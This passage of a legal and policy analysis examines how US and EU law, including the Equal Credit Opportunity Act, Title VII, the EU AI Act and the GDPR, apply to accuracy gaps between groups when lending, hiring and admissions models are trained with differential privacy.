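Caro and colleagues argue that US lending law, as regulators and courts have applied it, largely overlooks differential validity. If so, an accuracy gap caused by private training could go unnoticed. They found that guidance, enforcement and private lawsuits focus almost exclusively on differences in approval rates, interest rates and fees. In a 2013 case against the car lender Ally, for example, the CFPB found that dealers' markups were 0.29 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for White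 borrowers with similar base rates. The case did not address whether Ally's own risk assessments were equally accurate for both groups.

Lenders' internal tests can also miss accuracy gaps. One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, according to a lawyer who worked there and was interviewed by Black and colleagues. The lender considers a model low-risk if it does not make the historical disparity worse. If 8% of a group's borrowers defaulted in the past, a model that gives every member an 8% risk would match that rate exactly, but it would not distinguish the safest borrower from the riskiest. A differentially private model could therefore pass this test even if it had lost most of its useful detail.

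Caro and colleagues base their legal argument on the stated purpose of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is to make credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". If a model refuses creditworthy people in one group more often than in another, credit is not equally available to both groups. Checking for this has some precedent. In 2020, the CFPB gave the online lender Upstart a letter promising not to take certain enforcement actions if Upstart regularly tested its model's accuracy for each group.

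This proposal leaves difficult questions open. The statement of purpose does not specify how large an accuracy gap a court should treat as unlawful. Regulators would also have to decide what to do when approval rates and accuracy lead to opposite conclusions. Caro and colleagues suggest that their approach may still appeal to critics of disparate impact law, because lenders would have to make better predictions rather than produce equal outcomes.

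Other US rules cover only part of the problem. Credit card issuers must consider whether a customer can make the required payments, and banks' models must meet standards of soundness. A lender that approved people almost at random could break these rules, but the rules mainly address bad loans, not good borrowers who are refused. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires reasonable steps to keep credit reports accurate, but courts have not extended that duty to credit scores, which they treat as opinions that cannot be true or false.

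### US law in late 2026

The federal government has moved away from enforcing disparate impact law. On 23 April 2025, the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed agencies to give it low enforcement priority. The CFPB withdrew its 2012 guidance on disparate impact the following month. It has since issued a final rule removing disparate impact liability from Regulation B, which is being challenged in lawsuits filed in October 2026.

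Neither an executive order nor an agency rule can repeal a statute. According to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently found that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and the new rule does not settle that question. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and some lawyers argue that the Act's wording does not support disparate impact claims. Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that they can bring these claims under the Fair Housing Act.

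Job applicants can rely on the text of the law, because Congress wrote the disparate impact test into section 703(k) of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An employer must show that a challenged practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". This wording could make differentially private training harder to defend in hiring than in lending. Protecting past applicants' records is a real interest, but it has little to do with whether a new applicant can do the job. The employer would probably have to defend the whole model as job related and then explain why it had refused to adopt a less discriminatory version.

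Students have less federal protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits race discrimination by schools that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact alone. They depend on federal agencies, which now have instructions to give such cases low priority. A university also could not easily correct a gap by using race in its decisions, because the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions in 2023.

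Weaker supervision may affect lenders more than weaker liability. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law mostly waits for complaints, whereas financial regulators can examine a lender without one. Participants in the study by Black and colleagues said that these examinations, rather than private lawsuits, were the reason for most of their work. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

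The CFPB also said in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence. That could exclude almost any case about harm from differentially private training, because statistics would usually be the only evidence. Nobody at the lender would have intended the harm, and no applicant could detect it from their own refusal.

The ban on disparate treatment remains in force, so a lender that uses race to close an accuracy gap caused by private training faces the same federal legal risk as before. Ignoring the gap now carries less federal risk than it did. Lenders therefore have another reason to prefer remedies that do not use group labels.

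State and local law can address some discrimination by automated tools. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that included a failure to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare how often a tool selects or highly scores members of each group, not how well it recognises capable applicants in each. An employer could therefore publish an audit showing similar selection rates across groups for a differentially private hiring tool that had become much less accurate for one of them.

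### Law in the European Union

Annex III of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and determining admission to education. Under the Act's high-risk rules, a bank that develops its own model to assess creditworthiness is a provider and has duties that directly affect training with differential privacy.

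Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 13 requires a system's instructions to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for the specific groups on which it will be used. This requirement is closer than US practice to the measure Caro and colleagues want. A vendor whose private hiring model was less accurate for disabled applicants might have to tell employers so, even if the model selected disabled and other applicants at the same rate.

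Article 10(5) also makes it clearer that European providers may use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. The conditions include strict limits on reuse and strong privacy protection. Differential privacy could help providers meet these conditions if they wanted to share the results of their bias checks.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these high-risk rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them for the uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Providers can check the Act's current consolidated text before relying on either date.

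The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Articles 25 and 32 require organisations to protect personal data with measures that suit the risk, the cost and the state of the art, though the regulation does not require differential privacy by name. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The Board cited differential privacy as an example of a technique that regulators can take into account. A European lender may therefore have a stronger legal reason to adopt private training than an American one.

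The GDPR also protects the people a model assesses. Article 5 requires organisations to process personal data fairly, and Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. An agency that sold scores from a differentially private model could then be responsible for safeguards against wrong decisions, and could not leave them entirely to the lender.

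A European lender cannot excuse unfair predictions by pointing to its duty to protect the training data. Article 35 of the GDPR requires it to assess the risks before it starts evaluating people automatically on a large scale. That assessment would be a good place to compare several privacy budgets and training methods, report the errors for each group, and explain the lender's choice.
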